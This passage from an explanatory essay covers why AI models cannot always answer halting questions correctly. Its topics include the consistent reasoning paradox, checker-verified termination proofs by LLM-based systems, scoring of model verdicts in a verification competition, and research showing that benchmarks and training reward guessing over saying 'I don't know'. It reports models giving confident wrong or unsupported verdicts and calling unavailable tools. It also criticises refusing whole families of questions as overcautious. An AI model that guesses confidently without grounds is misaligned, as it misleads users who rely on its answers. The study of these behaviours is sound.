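In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) also conclude that a model that never answers wrongly must be able to say "I don't know", but they start from problems a computer can solve. They define consistent reasoning as answering a problem correctly however it is worded. They argue that an AI with human-level intelligence would have to reason this way, because people do.

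In one of their examples, a patient called Jen can receive two treatments that deliver a drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. She needs a total dose of 1 as quickly as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, she should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes equally long, so the problem has many correct answers.

A sentence can state a rate as a number, or it can give a program that calculates the rate as accurately as anyone asks. The second option is what makes the problem hard, and we can see why by going back to the programs that print 0 or 1 from the previous section. Set a₁ to 1, and let a program p determine a₂:

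| What p does | a₂ | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| stops after t steps and prints 1 | 1 + 2⁻ᵗ | only treatment 2 |
| stops after t steps and prints 0 | 1 − 2⁻ᵗ | only treatment 1 |
| anything else | 1 | any division of the dose |

We can calculate a₂ to within 2⁻ⁿ by running p for n steps. If p has stopped by then, we know a₂ exactly. Otherwise we answer 1, which is off by less than 2⁻ⁿ.

According to CRP I, the first of the paradox's five parts, an AI can be right about every problem in such a collection if each problem is worded in only one way. In our example, the AI stores an answer for the single sentence that describes two equal rates. For any other sentence, it calculates both rates more and more accurately until it can tell which is higher. If someone gives it a second description of the equal rates, it calculates forever but never gives a wrong answer.

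CRP II concerns an AI that accepts every wording and always answers. Bastounis and colleagues prove that it is wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. In our example, an AI that was always right about the treatments could also tell the programs that print 0 from those that print 1, which no total model can do. If the AI were wrong only finitely often, adding a table of corrections would make it always right, which is impossible. For an AI written in MATLAB, they can write down a trillion sentences that it gets wrong, each at most 3,312 characters longer than the AI itself. For a large language model, such sentences would be as unwieldy as the contrary program that contains the model's weights.

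CRP III is about detecting these errors, and its first half states that this is strictly harder than solving the problems. That sounds odd, since a checker could look up the right answer. But suppose the AI recommends treatment 1 and the answer key says treatment 2. The AI is wrong if the rates differ, but if they are equal, both answers are right. The checker would have to find out whether p ever prints a digit, which is as hard as the halting problem. Finding one correct plan is only as hard as the consistent guessing problem, which Taylor proved to be easier. (The second half of CRP III is the claim about being "almost sure", discussed below.)

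By CRP IV, an AI can be right about a problem for which no AI can give a valid explanation, which here means a proof. Suppose p searches all the proofs in ZF. If it finds a proof that treatment 1 alone is a best plan for the problem built from p, it prints 1, which makes treatment 2 better. If it finds a proof that treatment 2 alone is a best plan, it prints 0, which makes treatment 1 better. In either case, ZF would have proved something that running p shows to be false. So if ZF is consistent, p never stops, the rates are equal, and both plans are correct, but ZF can't prove either one correct. Someone who assumes that ZF is consistent can still explain the answer, so whether an explanation is possible depends on the axioms chosen.

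CRP V, the positive result, shows that an AI can accept every wording of a question along with a time limit of M minutes. Within that time, it either says "I know" and gives a correct answer with a proof, or says "I don't know".

### How this differs from the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues note that classical computability theory already makes hallucinations inevitable, and they call their paradox "a completely different phenomenon". The two do differ, because no total model answers all halting questions correctly even if every program comes in exactly one wording, whereas CRP I provides an AI for the treatment problems under that condition.

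The trouble with many wordings still comes from programs. Bastounis and colleagues describe the failures as questions in basic arithmetic and illustrate consistent reasoning with two people who are 178 and 179 centimetres tall. No theorem prevents an AI from comparing such heights correctly in every ordinary phrasing. The failures occur only when a sentence uses a program in place of a number. In our example, the proof is the one about printing 0 or 1.

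The errors in this example also wouldn't harm Jen. If p stops after 100 steps, the two plans differ by about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ seconds. If an AI only had to find a plan within a billionth of a second of the best one, it could do so for every sentence by calculating both rates to about ten decimal places.

### The "I don't know" function

The AI in CRP V has to compute something that Bastounis and colleagues call the "I don't know" function, at least implicitly. For the treatment problems, we can write it like this:

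K(s, M) = 1 if the AI says "I know" about sentence s within M minutes, and 0 otherwise.

As M grows, K(s, M) can change from 0 to 1 but never back, because a proof found in ten minutes is still a proof after twenty. So for each sentence s, the values settle on a limit K(s), which is 1 if the AI will ever know s and 0 if it never will. In the treatment example, K(s) is 1 exactly when the rates differ.

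A program can compute K(s, M) for any given M, and so approach K(s) from below, but it can't compute K(s) itself. If it could, it could determine whether the two rates are equal, and therefore whether p ever prints a digit. A value of 1 is final as soon as it appears, but a value of 0 after M minutes could mean either that the rates are equal or that they first differ at a decimal place the AI hasn't reached.

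This is why the AI needs M as an input. Without a limit, it would run forever on sentences with K(s) = 0 and never output "I don't know". For each sentence with K(s) = 1, some M is large enough, and trying M = 1, 2, 3, ... will eventually reach it. But this search never ends if K(s) = 0, and no program can always tell the two cases apart.

The same function describes a model that searches for halting proofs in ZF. Its "I don't know" means "I found no proof in M minutes". A proof may still exist, so a user with more time may sensibly ask again with a larger M.

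### Can a system be "almost sure"?

The second half of CRP III states that no randomised checker can detect the AI's errors with a probability above one half on every input. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI with human-level intelligence either knows with 100% certainty that it is right or is no more certain than if it had tossed a coin, so it can't be "almost sure".

The theorem is plausible because, as with sampled answers, tossing coins doesn't extend what a checker can reliably do. If a checker gives the right verdict with a probability above one half on every sentence in some collection, adding up the probabilities over its coin tosses yields a checker without randomness that is always right on that collection.

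The conclusion about certainty goes much further. The probability in the theorem comes from the checker's own coin tosses, while the question stays fixed. But people who say they are 95% sure usually mean, roughly, that they are right about 95% of the time when their evidence is this good. Suppose an AI answers 95% of users' questions correctly, and a checker approves every answer. The checker's verdict is right 95% of the time. The checker doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition, because its verdict is right with probability zero on each of the AI's mistakes, but users can still rely on the 95% figure.

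No known proof settles whether Antihydra halts, but a model can reasonably be almost sure of the answer. CRP III does not require the model to say 50%, and the evidence supports much more confidence than that. The random-walk estimate could be misleading, though, so a careful model would not take the estimate's 28 billion zeros literally.

The theorem doesn't provide 100% certainty either. A checker may always be right on some collection of sentences but have no way to test whether a new sentence belongs to it. Its user then doesn't know which verdicts to trust.

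### Answers that can change

So far, an answer has been final once a model gives it. In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently studied procedures that may change their answers, and for these the halting problem becomes easy:

```
program V, with input p:
    show "runs forever"
    run p
    show "halts"
```

If p runs forever, the first answer is correct and stays on the screen. If p halts, V replaces it with "halts", which is correct and doesn't change again. V therefore changes its answer at most once and is right in the limit about every halting question.

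The contrary program can't make V permanently wrong. Suppose a program runs V on itself, gets "runs forever" as the first answer, and then stops. V follows the run and changes its answer to "halts" when the program stops. To prevent that correction, the program would have to wait for V's final answer, and V never indicates that an answer is final.

This also makes V unsatisfactory for a user. For the five-state champion, V shows a false answer for the first 47,176,869 steps. For Antihydra, it would have shown "runs forever" through all 275 billion simulated rounds, and nobody knows whether that answer is correct. V is not sound in the sense used here, because it gives false definite answers along the way. If it showed "I don't know" until the program halted, it would be sound, but it would never answer "runs forever".

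Some questions can't be answered correctly for every program, even by a system that can revise its answers. One is whether a program's display, which shows 0 or 1, ever stops changing. Suppose a system M continually shows its current answer to this question, and consider a program that reads M's answer about the program itself. The program keeps switching its digit while M shows "yes" and leaves it alone while M shows "no". If M settles on "yes", the display changes forever, and if M settles on "no", the display stops changing, so M is wrong in both cases. If M never settles, it has no answer in the limit.

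A model can benefit from running a program without giving V's false answers if it reports what it has seen so far. The statement "It has not halted after 10 million steps" remains true of the five-state champion even after the machine halts.

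## Answers backed by checked proofs, tools or outside information

Even an unreliable model can give trustworthy answers to halting questions if it supplies a certificate with each answer, which is evidence that a separate checker can verify mechanically. For "halts", the number of steps the program takes is enough. If no certificate passes, the system abstains.

```
program N, with question q:
    repeat six times:
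        ask the model for an answer to q and a certificate
        run the checker on them, up to a time limit
        if the checker accepts:
            return the answer
    return "I don't know"
```

If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts a certificate only if the answer is true, then N is sound too, because it gives a definite answer only with an accepted certificate. This holds even if the model generates its proposals at random. A better model only makes N abstain less often. Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues call this method guess-and-check in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (2024).

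Like every total sound system, N must leave some halting questions unanswered, including the one about its own contrary program. That program halts because N abstains, so a record of the run would be a valid certificate. But the model inside N can't supply a certificate for "halts" that the checker accepts. If it did, N would return "halts", the contrary program would loop, and the checker would have accepted evidence for a false answer. A different system can find the certificate and answer correctly.

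### A quantity that keeps falling

Developers usually want to know whether a loop stops for every input. Test runs can't show this when there are infinitely many inputs, but a ranking function can. It assigns a whole number to each state of the program (the current values of its variables). The number must not be negative while the loop continues and must fall in every round. A whole number can't keep falling without going below zero, so the loop must stop.

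For program A, which counts down from ten, n itself is a ranking function. The next loop is harder.

```
program J, with whole numbers x and y as input:
    while x > 0:
        x = x - y
        y = y + 1
    stop
```

If y starts negative, x rises at first, so x is not a ranking function. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no linear expression ax + by + c works either. Each round lowers the expression by ay − b. If a is not zero, this amount is negative for some values of y, so the expression rises. If a is zero, b must be negative for the expression to fall, but then the expression is negative once y is large enough.

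A quadratic expression does work:

f(x, y) = 2x + (y − 1)²

After one round its value is 2(x − y) + y², which equals 2x + (y − 1)² − 1. So f falls by exactly 1 each time, and it is positive as long as x is. These two facts prove that J halts on every input. Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, give the same function for a version of the loop in which y has the opposite sign. Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, J runs for seven rounds:

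| Rounds completed | x | y | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | 19 |
| 1 | 7 | −1 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 7 | −2 | 5 | 12 |

Li and colleagues instead use a two-phase ranking function, the pair (−y, x). The value −y falls until it is negative, and from then on x falls. Both proofs assume integers of unlimited size. Integers in C programs can overflow, and Li and colleagues leave that problem to other tools.

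A ranking function can be easy to check even when it is hard to find. Another of Medley and Manolios's examples is a loop that multiplies a by 3 and b by 2 as long as a is positive and smaller than b. The ratio b/a shrinks by a third each round, but this alone doesn't prove that the loop stops, because a fraction can shrink forever. A ranking function that works is 3b/a, rounded down. Each round, 3b/a drops to 2b/a, which is a fall of more than 1 because b is larger than a, so the rounded value falls too. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved this problem in only two of twenty attempts.

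### A set of states the program never leaves

The certificate for the answer "runs forever" can be a recurrent set. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* defines this as a non-empty set of states in which every state has a next state also in the set. A program that reaches such a set can run forever.

```
program Q, with a whole number x as input:
    while x is not 0:
        x = x - 2
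    stop
```

Starting from 7, Q goes through 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on, skipping 0. The odd numbers are a recurrent set. To accept this certificate, a checker must confirm that 7 is odd, that 0 is not odd, and that subtracting 2 from an odd number gives an odd number.

*Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) points out that every program that runs forever has a recurrent set, because the states of an infinite run form one. But confirming that a set is recurrent can be as hard as the original question. For program B, which searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the obvious candidate is the set of all even numbers from 4 up. The loop continues from each of these states only if every such number is the sum of two primes, so the checker would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

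For any sound checker, some programs that run forever have no certificate that the checker will accept. Otherwise, a program could try all certificates on all programs and list exactly the ones that run forever, which is impossible.

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked models for certificates of non-termination in the format of a software verification competition. Each certificate is a graph of program states with a cycle in it, and a tool called UAutomizer checks whether the program can follow that cycle forever. Models often gave the right verdict but failed to produce a valid graph.

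Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler format, a formula that describes all inputs on which the program runs forever. For Q, the formula is "x is odd or x is negative". The formula "x is negative" would be incomplete because it misses 7. The researchers scored each formula by using the theorem prover Z3 to test whether it was equivalent to one written by a person. A new program has no such reference formula, so the checker needs to check the formula against the code, for example by confirming that it describes a recurrent set, as it does for Q.

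### Language models as proposers

Kamath and colleagues tested guess-and-check with GPT-4 on 281 C programs, each with one loop, that they believed to terminate. With a basic prompt and several attempts, GPT-4 found proofs that passed the checker for 49 programs (17%). Their system LOOPY, which also explains ranking functions to the model, proved that 181 of the programs terminate (64%). UAutomizer, which doesn't use a language model, proved it for 236 (84%). Between them, the two systems proved it for 255 (91%).

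A ranking function often depends on a supporting fact. Suppose a loop subtracts y from x while x is positive, and an earlier line set y to 3. Then x falls in every round only because y stays positive. A fact that is true when the loop starts and stays true after each round is called a loop invariant. GPT-4 often mixed the necessary invariants with false ones or spread them over several replies. LOOPY pools the proposals and discards those that the checker can't confirm, until it can confirm all the remaining ones together. In a separate test on proving stated properties other than termination, LOOPY succeeded on 398 of 469 programs, while GPT-4 with a basic prompt succeeded on 237.

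Li and colleagues' system, RAINFALL, gives the model a program with four marked gaps. The model fills them with code that calculates a ranking function before and after each round, and with assertions that the function falls and doesn't drop below zero too early. RAINFALL then makes three checks:

| Check | A mistake it catches in program J |
|---|---|
| The original code is unchanged | The model replaces x = x − y with x = x − 1, and its ranking function fits only the altered program |
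| The assertions are complete | The model proposes (−y, x) but doesn't assert that x falls in the second phase |
| UAutomizer can prove the assertions | The model proposes (−y, x − 2), and both parts are already negative at x = 1, y = 1, although the loop runs again |

If a check fails, RAINFALL reports the problem to the model and prompts it again, with at most six queries in total. If no proposal passes, it returns "Unknown".

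Li and colleagues ran several systems on 358 C programs, some of which appear twice because they belong to both source collections. RAINFALL and LOOPY used the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| System | Programs proved to terminate |
|---|---|
| UAutomizer alone | 283 (79%) |
| PROTON 2.1, winner of the competition's 2026 termination category | 311 (87%) |
| LOOPY | 314 (88%) |
| RAINFALL | 333 (93%) |
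| RAINFALL or PROTON 2.1 | 346 (97%) |

UAutomizer confirmed 333 proofs when the model supplied the ranking functions, 50 more than it found alone. Some of the remaining failures were due to the checking rather than the model's guesses. UAutomizer couldn't verify the model's ranking functions for five programs within 60 seconds, but it verified three of the five when the limit was 600 seconds.

All 358 programs terminate, so the experiment couldn't test whether RAINFALL would wrongly approve a program that runs forever. Confidence in its soundness must come from the three checks and UAutomizer. Li and colleagues write that omitting any check would make the system unsound.

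A model can also propose an upper limit on the number of rounds. For J, the starting value of f is such a limit, since f falls by 1 each round and can't fall below 1 while the loop continues. A checker then only has to prove that the loop never exceeds the limit. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* describes LIFT, a system that works this way and proved termination for 152 of 171 programs in its developers' test. When Li and colleagues reran LIFT with their own model and time limits, it proved termination for 140 of 170.

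Medley and Manolios instead use the theorem prover ACL2s to break a function into simple loops. The model proposes a ranking function for each loop that ACL2s can't handle, and ACL2s assembles the full proof. They tested this on new problems made by joining two known functions, so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The combined system solved 39% more problems than the best model with ordinary feedback from the prover, and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone. The model often failed on a joined function even when it could handle both parts separately. In a preliminary test of non-termination, GPT-5 produced a certificate for a program that every entrant in a 2025 competition had failed on.

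### Theories with a decision procedure

The checker needs a time limit because proving an assertion about a program is undecidable in general. But some checks have a procedure that always finishes. The conditions for the ranking function (−y, x) involve only whole numbers, addition and comparison, so they are statements of Presburger arithmetic, one of the decidable theories that Imamura lists. The function f contains a square, which Presburger arithmetic can't express. But the two facts about f hold for all real numbers, so a decision procedure for the elementary theory of the real numbers can confirm them.

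These theories are decidable because they can't express all of ordinary arithmetic. Presburger arithmetic can express 3x, as x + x + x, but not the product of two variables, so it can't define the prime numbers or state Goldbach's conjecture. The theory of the real numbers has multiplication but can't single out the whole numbers. If it could, it would contain ordinary arithmetic and be undecidable. Even in a decidable theory, deciding a statement can be slow. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic needs a doubly exponential number of steps on some statements.

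Termination can be undecidable even when each check is decidable, including for programs that only add and subtract. Marvin Minsky showed that programs with two whole-number variables can imitate any Turing machine if they can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. For such a program, a procedure can test any proposed ranking function expressible in Presburger arithmetic, but no procedure can always tell whether a suitable one exists.

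A model can use a decision procedure as a tool by translating a user's question into a formula. The procedure guarantees a correct answer for the formula, but the model may have mistranslated the question. RAINFALL's first check addresses this problem by comparing the model's program with the original. A question in ordinary English has no such original, so the user has to inspect the translation.

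### Languages in which every program stops

Another approach is to restrict the programs. If a language's only loops have the form "repeat n times", where n is fixed before the loop begins, every program in it stops, so the correct answer to every halting question about it is "halts". Program A is easy to write in this language. It is impossible to write the version with a plus sign, which runs forever, or the contrary program, which needs a line that loops forever.

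The language also excludes some useful programs. Program B can be written only with a limit on how many numbers it tests. The Ackermann function can't be written at all, because it grows too fast for loops of this kind, even though it always has a value. Theorem provers such as Lean, Rocq and ACL2 allow more programs, but as Medley and Manolios explain, they accept a recursive function into their logic only after someone has proved that it terminates. The programmer or a model has to find that proof, often in the form of a ranking function.

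No language of this kind can include every function that some always-stopping program computes. Suppose all its programs stop on every input, and another program can list them. Then consider this program:

```
program Z, with a whole number n as input:
    run program number n from the list on input n
    return its result plus 1
```

Z always stops, because every program on the list does. But Z gives a different result from program number n on input n, so no program in the language computes the same function as Z. Such a language therefore can't contain an interpreter for itself, since Z would then be easy to write in it.

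The same argument applies to checkers. A program can try all certificates and list every program that a sound checker certifies as halting on all inputs. If Z uses this list, it halts on every input, but the checker accepts no certificate for it, so longer time limits don't help.

Even in the restricted language, some questions other than whether a program halts are undecidable. For any program p, the language can express a program that runs p for n steps and returns 1 if p has stopped and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it returns 1 for some n exactly if p halts, so deciding whether it ever returns 1 would decide whether p halts.

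### The oracle escape

Outside information is the remaining possible way to avoid choosing between refusing and guessing. Shi and colleagues argue that retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, offers an "absolute escape" from their impossibility theorem. They model retrieval as an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question of a given kind in one step. They state in Theorem 3.1 that there is a truth on which every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with an oracle never does.

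The part about the oracle is true by definition, because the correct answer to each question is whatever the oracle returns, and the model copies it. The proof of the other part takes a model and defines an oracle that contradicts it on one input. This gives a different oracle for each model, but the theorem requires a single oracle that contradicts every model. An oracle for the halting problem repairs the proof, because every ordinary model fails on infinitely many halting questions.

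A model with a halting oracle could answer every halting question about ordinary programs. It still couldn't answer every halting question about programs that can also use the oracle, because one of those programs could run the model to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite.

A retrieval database is much weaker than an oracle. It holds finitely many documents, and a model combined with it is still an ordinary program, with its own contrary program. Retrieval is still useful, because a database can contain the proof that the five-state busy beaver champion halts, or a result that appeared after the model's training. But someone has to find an answer before it can be stored. The same is true of Shi and colleagues' other escape route, in which a model keeps learning new facts. Each update may add correct answers, but it doesn't provide a method for finding them all.

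Their experiment tested fact lookup rather than halting questions. They gave Mistral-7B invented scientific facts, such as that "Aurorium" is a room-temperature superconductor, and asked it 1,000 questions about them. They compared retrieval alone, further training alone, and a hybrid that retrieves facts and trains the model on the frequently used ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy when 15% of the data was corrupted |
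|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | about 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Further training alone | about 81.0% | not applicable |
| Hybrid | about 96.5% | 92.3% |

The results suggest that storing common facts in the model protects it against a faulty database. They don't show that retrieval completely removes the choice between refusing and guessing, since retrieval alone got about 14 of the 1,000 questions wrong even though the answers were in the collection. The theorem's oracle, by contrast, makes no errors and can't be corrupted.

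### Principled abstention

Shi and colleagues also propose that a system assess how complex a question is before answering. If the question exceeds what the system can compute, it should practice what they call "principled abstention" by stating its limits or asking for a verified tool. This is sensible advice, and following it avoids the false confidence that their theorem treats as a failure.

Their criterion is hard to apply, however, because no single halting question exceeds what a computer can do, and refusing the whole undecidable family would be far too cautious. They write that in high-stakes uses, a task must lie strictly within the system's computational class. Taken literally, this would rule out general termination checkers, even though RAINFALL found verified proofs for 93% of its test programs.

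A system can choose how to answer a question by looking at its form instead of trying to measure its difficulty. If the question is a formula of Presburger arithmetic, the system can recognise this from the symbols and run the decision procedure. If the question concerns an arbitrary program, the system can ask a model for a certificate and abstain if none passes the check. It can then report the program, the method and the time limit, so that the user knows what another attempt would have to change.

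## What models do with real termination questions, and what scoring rewards

RAINFALL gives a definite answer only after a checker has accepted a proof. People who ask a chatbot whether their loop will finish usually have no checker, so they depend on the model's answer alone. Sultan and colleagues measured how good such answers are on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 SV-COMP, a yearly competition for software verification tools.

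In this competition, a program counts as non-terminating if even one choice of inputs makes it run forever. Otherwise, it counts as terminating, and 65.6% of the programs do terminate. The programs range from 45 to almost 97,000 tokens, with an average of about 6,000, and include both synthetic puzzles and real-world code.

The study covered five models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models with public weights, CWM and Qwen3-32B. All except GPT-4o reason at length before they answer. Every model got the same prompt. It had to answer "terminates", "doesn't terminate" or "unknown", and include a certificate with every "doesn't terminate". Under the scoring rules in the prompt, right answers earned points, wrong answers lost points, and "unknown" did neither. The prompt recommended "unknown" when a model couldn't decide confidently, but it didn't give the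 number of points, and neither of its two worked examples had "unknown" as the answer.

### The price of a wrong verdict

Sultan and colleagues scored the answers by the competition's own rules.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "doesn't terminate", valid certificate | +1 |
| Correct "doesn't terminate", invalid certificate | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "doesn't terminate" | −16 |
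| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

A wrong "terminates" costs the most because a developer who believes it may release software with an infinite loop.

These numbers determine when a guess pays. Suppose a model is right to give a program a probability p of terminating. Answering "terminates" then earns, on average,

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32.

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability of being right, is above 32/34, or about 94.1%. A model that is 90% sure would lose 1.4 points on average by answering.

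For "doesn't terminate", let q be the probability that this verdict is right, and v the probability that the certificate passes if it is. The average gain is qv − 16(1 − q), which is positive only if

q > 16/(16 + v).

With a certificate that is sure to pass, the threshold is 16/17, again about 94.1%, because in both cases a wrong answer loses sixteen times as many points as a correct one gains. If only 41.4% of certificates pass, as with GPT-5, the threshold rises to about 97.5%. A model with that pass rate should therefore answer "unknown" whenever p is between 2.5% and 94.1%.

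Plain accuracy grading has no such zone. Answering "terminates" to every question would get 65.6% of them right, but under the competition's rules it would lose an average of 9.7 points per program, before the weighting described below.

### Ten samples and a vote

The models sample their answers, so Sultan and colleagues generated 20 for each program. They calculated one score from single answers picked at random and another from a vote among ten answers drawn from the 20. If all the definite answers in the vote agreed, they adopted that verdict, and if any disagreed, they recorded "unknown". Answers of "unknown" didn't count in the vote, so nine of those and one "terminates" would produce "terminates".

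| Model | Score, single answers | Score, voting | "Unknown", single answers | "Unknown", voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

A perfect score is 4,079. The three best tools in the 2025 competition were PROTON with 3,685, UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third.

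This ranking is rough. The models weren't official entrants, and they ran on different hardware from the tools, which had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The competition also accepts a certificate if any of several checkers approves it, whereas Sultan and colleagues used only one, which probably lowered the models' scores. The four categories of programs count equally, although the smallest has 34 programs and the largest about 1,820. One wrong "terminates" in the smallest category therefore lowers the score by about 550 points, nearly three times GPT-5's lead over UAutomizer.

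GPT-4o's single answers scored far below zero, which is what a model would score by always saying "unknown". GPT-4o abstained much more often than the other models, but evidently still gave too many wrong answers. Judging whether a model has good judgement or is reckless therefore requires knowing how often its other answers are right, as well as how often it says "unknown".

Voting helps because many wrong answers don't recur consistently across samples. Suppose each sample is right about a given program with probability r and wrong otherwise, independently of the other samples.

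| r | All ten right | All ten wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90.4% | almost never | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | almost never | 65.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | almost never | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| 0 | never | always | never |

Voting almost always turns 50/50 guesses into abstentions. It doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, as the bottom row shows, and it discards some correct answers even when the model is 99% reliable.

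Whether the vote looks like an improvement depends on the scoring. Sultan and colleagues also report F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that rewards a model for finding all the programs of a given type without mislabelling others. Their version counts "unknown" as a mistake. On non-terminating programs, voting lowered Claude's F1 from 0.96 to 0.89 and Qwen's from 0.78 to 0.59, while the two models' competition scores, based on the same samples, rose by 711 and 2,670 points.

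### Right verdicts with invalid certificates

When GPT-5 correctly classified a program as non-terminating, its certificate passed the check 41.4% of the time. The rate was 40.7% for Claude and between 24.8% and 30.6% for the other three models. Formatting mistakes explain few of the failures, since GPT-5 made none and Claude made them in about 5% of cases. Most of the failed certificates were well-formed graphs that UAutomizer rejected because of their content.

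The published rates also show how many of the answers were wrong. Out of every 100 times that GPT-5 answered "doesn't terminate":

| Outcome | Answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with a valid certificate | about 40 | +40 |
| Right, with an invalid certificate | about 57 | 0 |
| Wrong | about 3 | −50 |

More than half of GPT-5's non-termination verdicts came without a valid proof, so they were guesses, but about 95% of those guesses were right. A model can evidently recognise that a program runs forever much more reliably than it can prove it.

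But a user can't tell the 57 from the 3 without further work. Accepting only certified answers means giving up 57 correct verdicts to avoid 3 false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty for an error, and in this competition the penalty is large enough. Before the weighting by category, the three wrong answers lost more points than the 40 certified ones earned, so GPT-5 would have scored slightly higher by replacing every "doesn't terminate" with "unknown". Access to the checker would have raised its score further. An uncertified "doesn't terminate" can't earn points under these rules, so a wrapper that withheld those answers would keep the 40 points and lose none.

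A model that gives an invalid certificate may still have a good reason for its verdict. The programs for which GPT-5's certificates failed averaged 10,356 tokens, against 4,874 for those with valid certificates, and a model may understand a long program without managing to draw the whole graph correctly. On 40 short programs, Claude produced a valid graph in 80% of attempts, and it succeeded in 87% when it only had to write a formula for the inputs that make the program run forever. For some programs it got the formula right and the graph wrong, and for others the reverse. On 40 further programs with squares and products, its success with formulas fell to 76.7%. It usually failed because it forgot a condition that applied before the loop or described only some of the relevant inputs.

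Models didn't have to give a certificate when they answered "terminates". So for about two thirds of the programs, the study only compares the model's verdict with the competition's recorded answer, which doesn't show whether the model had an argument or guessed.

The models may also have memorized some answers, because the programs and their verdicts are public and could have been in the training data. Sultan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because scores fell as programs got longer and because renaming variables and functions made no difference in a test on another collection. They have not yet tested systematically rewritten programs. GPT-5 made almost no errors on plain loops, arrays and recursion, but it failed on 15% of the multi-threaded programs, in which several computations run at once, mostly by claiming that they might never stop.

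### Where "I don't know" is the right answer

All 2,328 programs have known verdicts, so a perfect entrant would never answer "unknown". The test could not include a program such as Antihydra, on which nobody can soundly give a definite answer. The results therefore show that frontier models of 2025 seldom abstain, and are seldom wrong, on programs whose behaviour experts have already established. They don't show what those models would do with an open question. The RAINFALL experiment by Li and colleagues used a newer model but has the same limitation, since all of its programs terminate.

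Tests in other subjects do include questions without an answer. One is AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports their finding that additional training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in fields the training had covered. The average comes from only two pairs of models, so the exact figure may not hold for other models.

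Ravikumar's explanation is that this kind of training usually rewards only a correct final answer. With GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the model gets a reward if its number matches the answer key and none for declining, even if the problem is hopeless. Ravikumar also cites Yin and colleagues, who trained models on GSM8K in this way and then tested whether they would call unavailable software tools. The models made such calls more often than before the training, which had not involved any tools. This fits the idea that the models had learned a general habit of always producing something.

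*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of this habit inside ten small open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The questions came from three datasets. The first has questions with and without a definitive answer, the second has questions about passages that may not contain the answer, and the third has questions for which a document the model would need has been removed.

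A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token it might produce next. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest logit among tokens that begin a normal answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure":

Δ = (best answering logit) − (best abstaining logit).

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering, and its most likely answering token is e^Δ times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25 for a Qwen model, a ratio of about 26. The sign of Δ predicted whether the full reply would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

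The models could partly distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, Δ was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But Δ was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Δ is nearly a sum of contributions from the model's components, so Nguyen and colleagues could look for the ones that matter. They gave each component a setting between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the settings together to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then, in separate runs, they pushed all the settings towards 1 and towards 0 to see which resisted. Typically about 5% did. The components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the answering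 components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, but strengthening the abstaining components even a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers.

These findings suggest that many false answers occur because the model fails to use information it already has. This can only partly explain false answers to halting questions. No program can recognise exactly the questions that a given set of axioms leaves undecided, so no arrangement of components could make the signal perfect. None of the three datasets is about programs that may run forever, and it is not known whether the same components matter for questions about them.

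### Grading that rewards guessing

The best-known account of why models guess is by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that developers select and tune models to do well on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice. On a halting question with two possible answers, the likelier one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so choosing it earns at least half a point on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even when a question has thousands of possible answers, a guess has some chance of earning the point, and a wrong guess scores the same as abstaining.

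The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but may still score an abstention lower than a helpful reply that contains factual errors.

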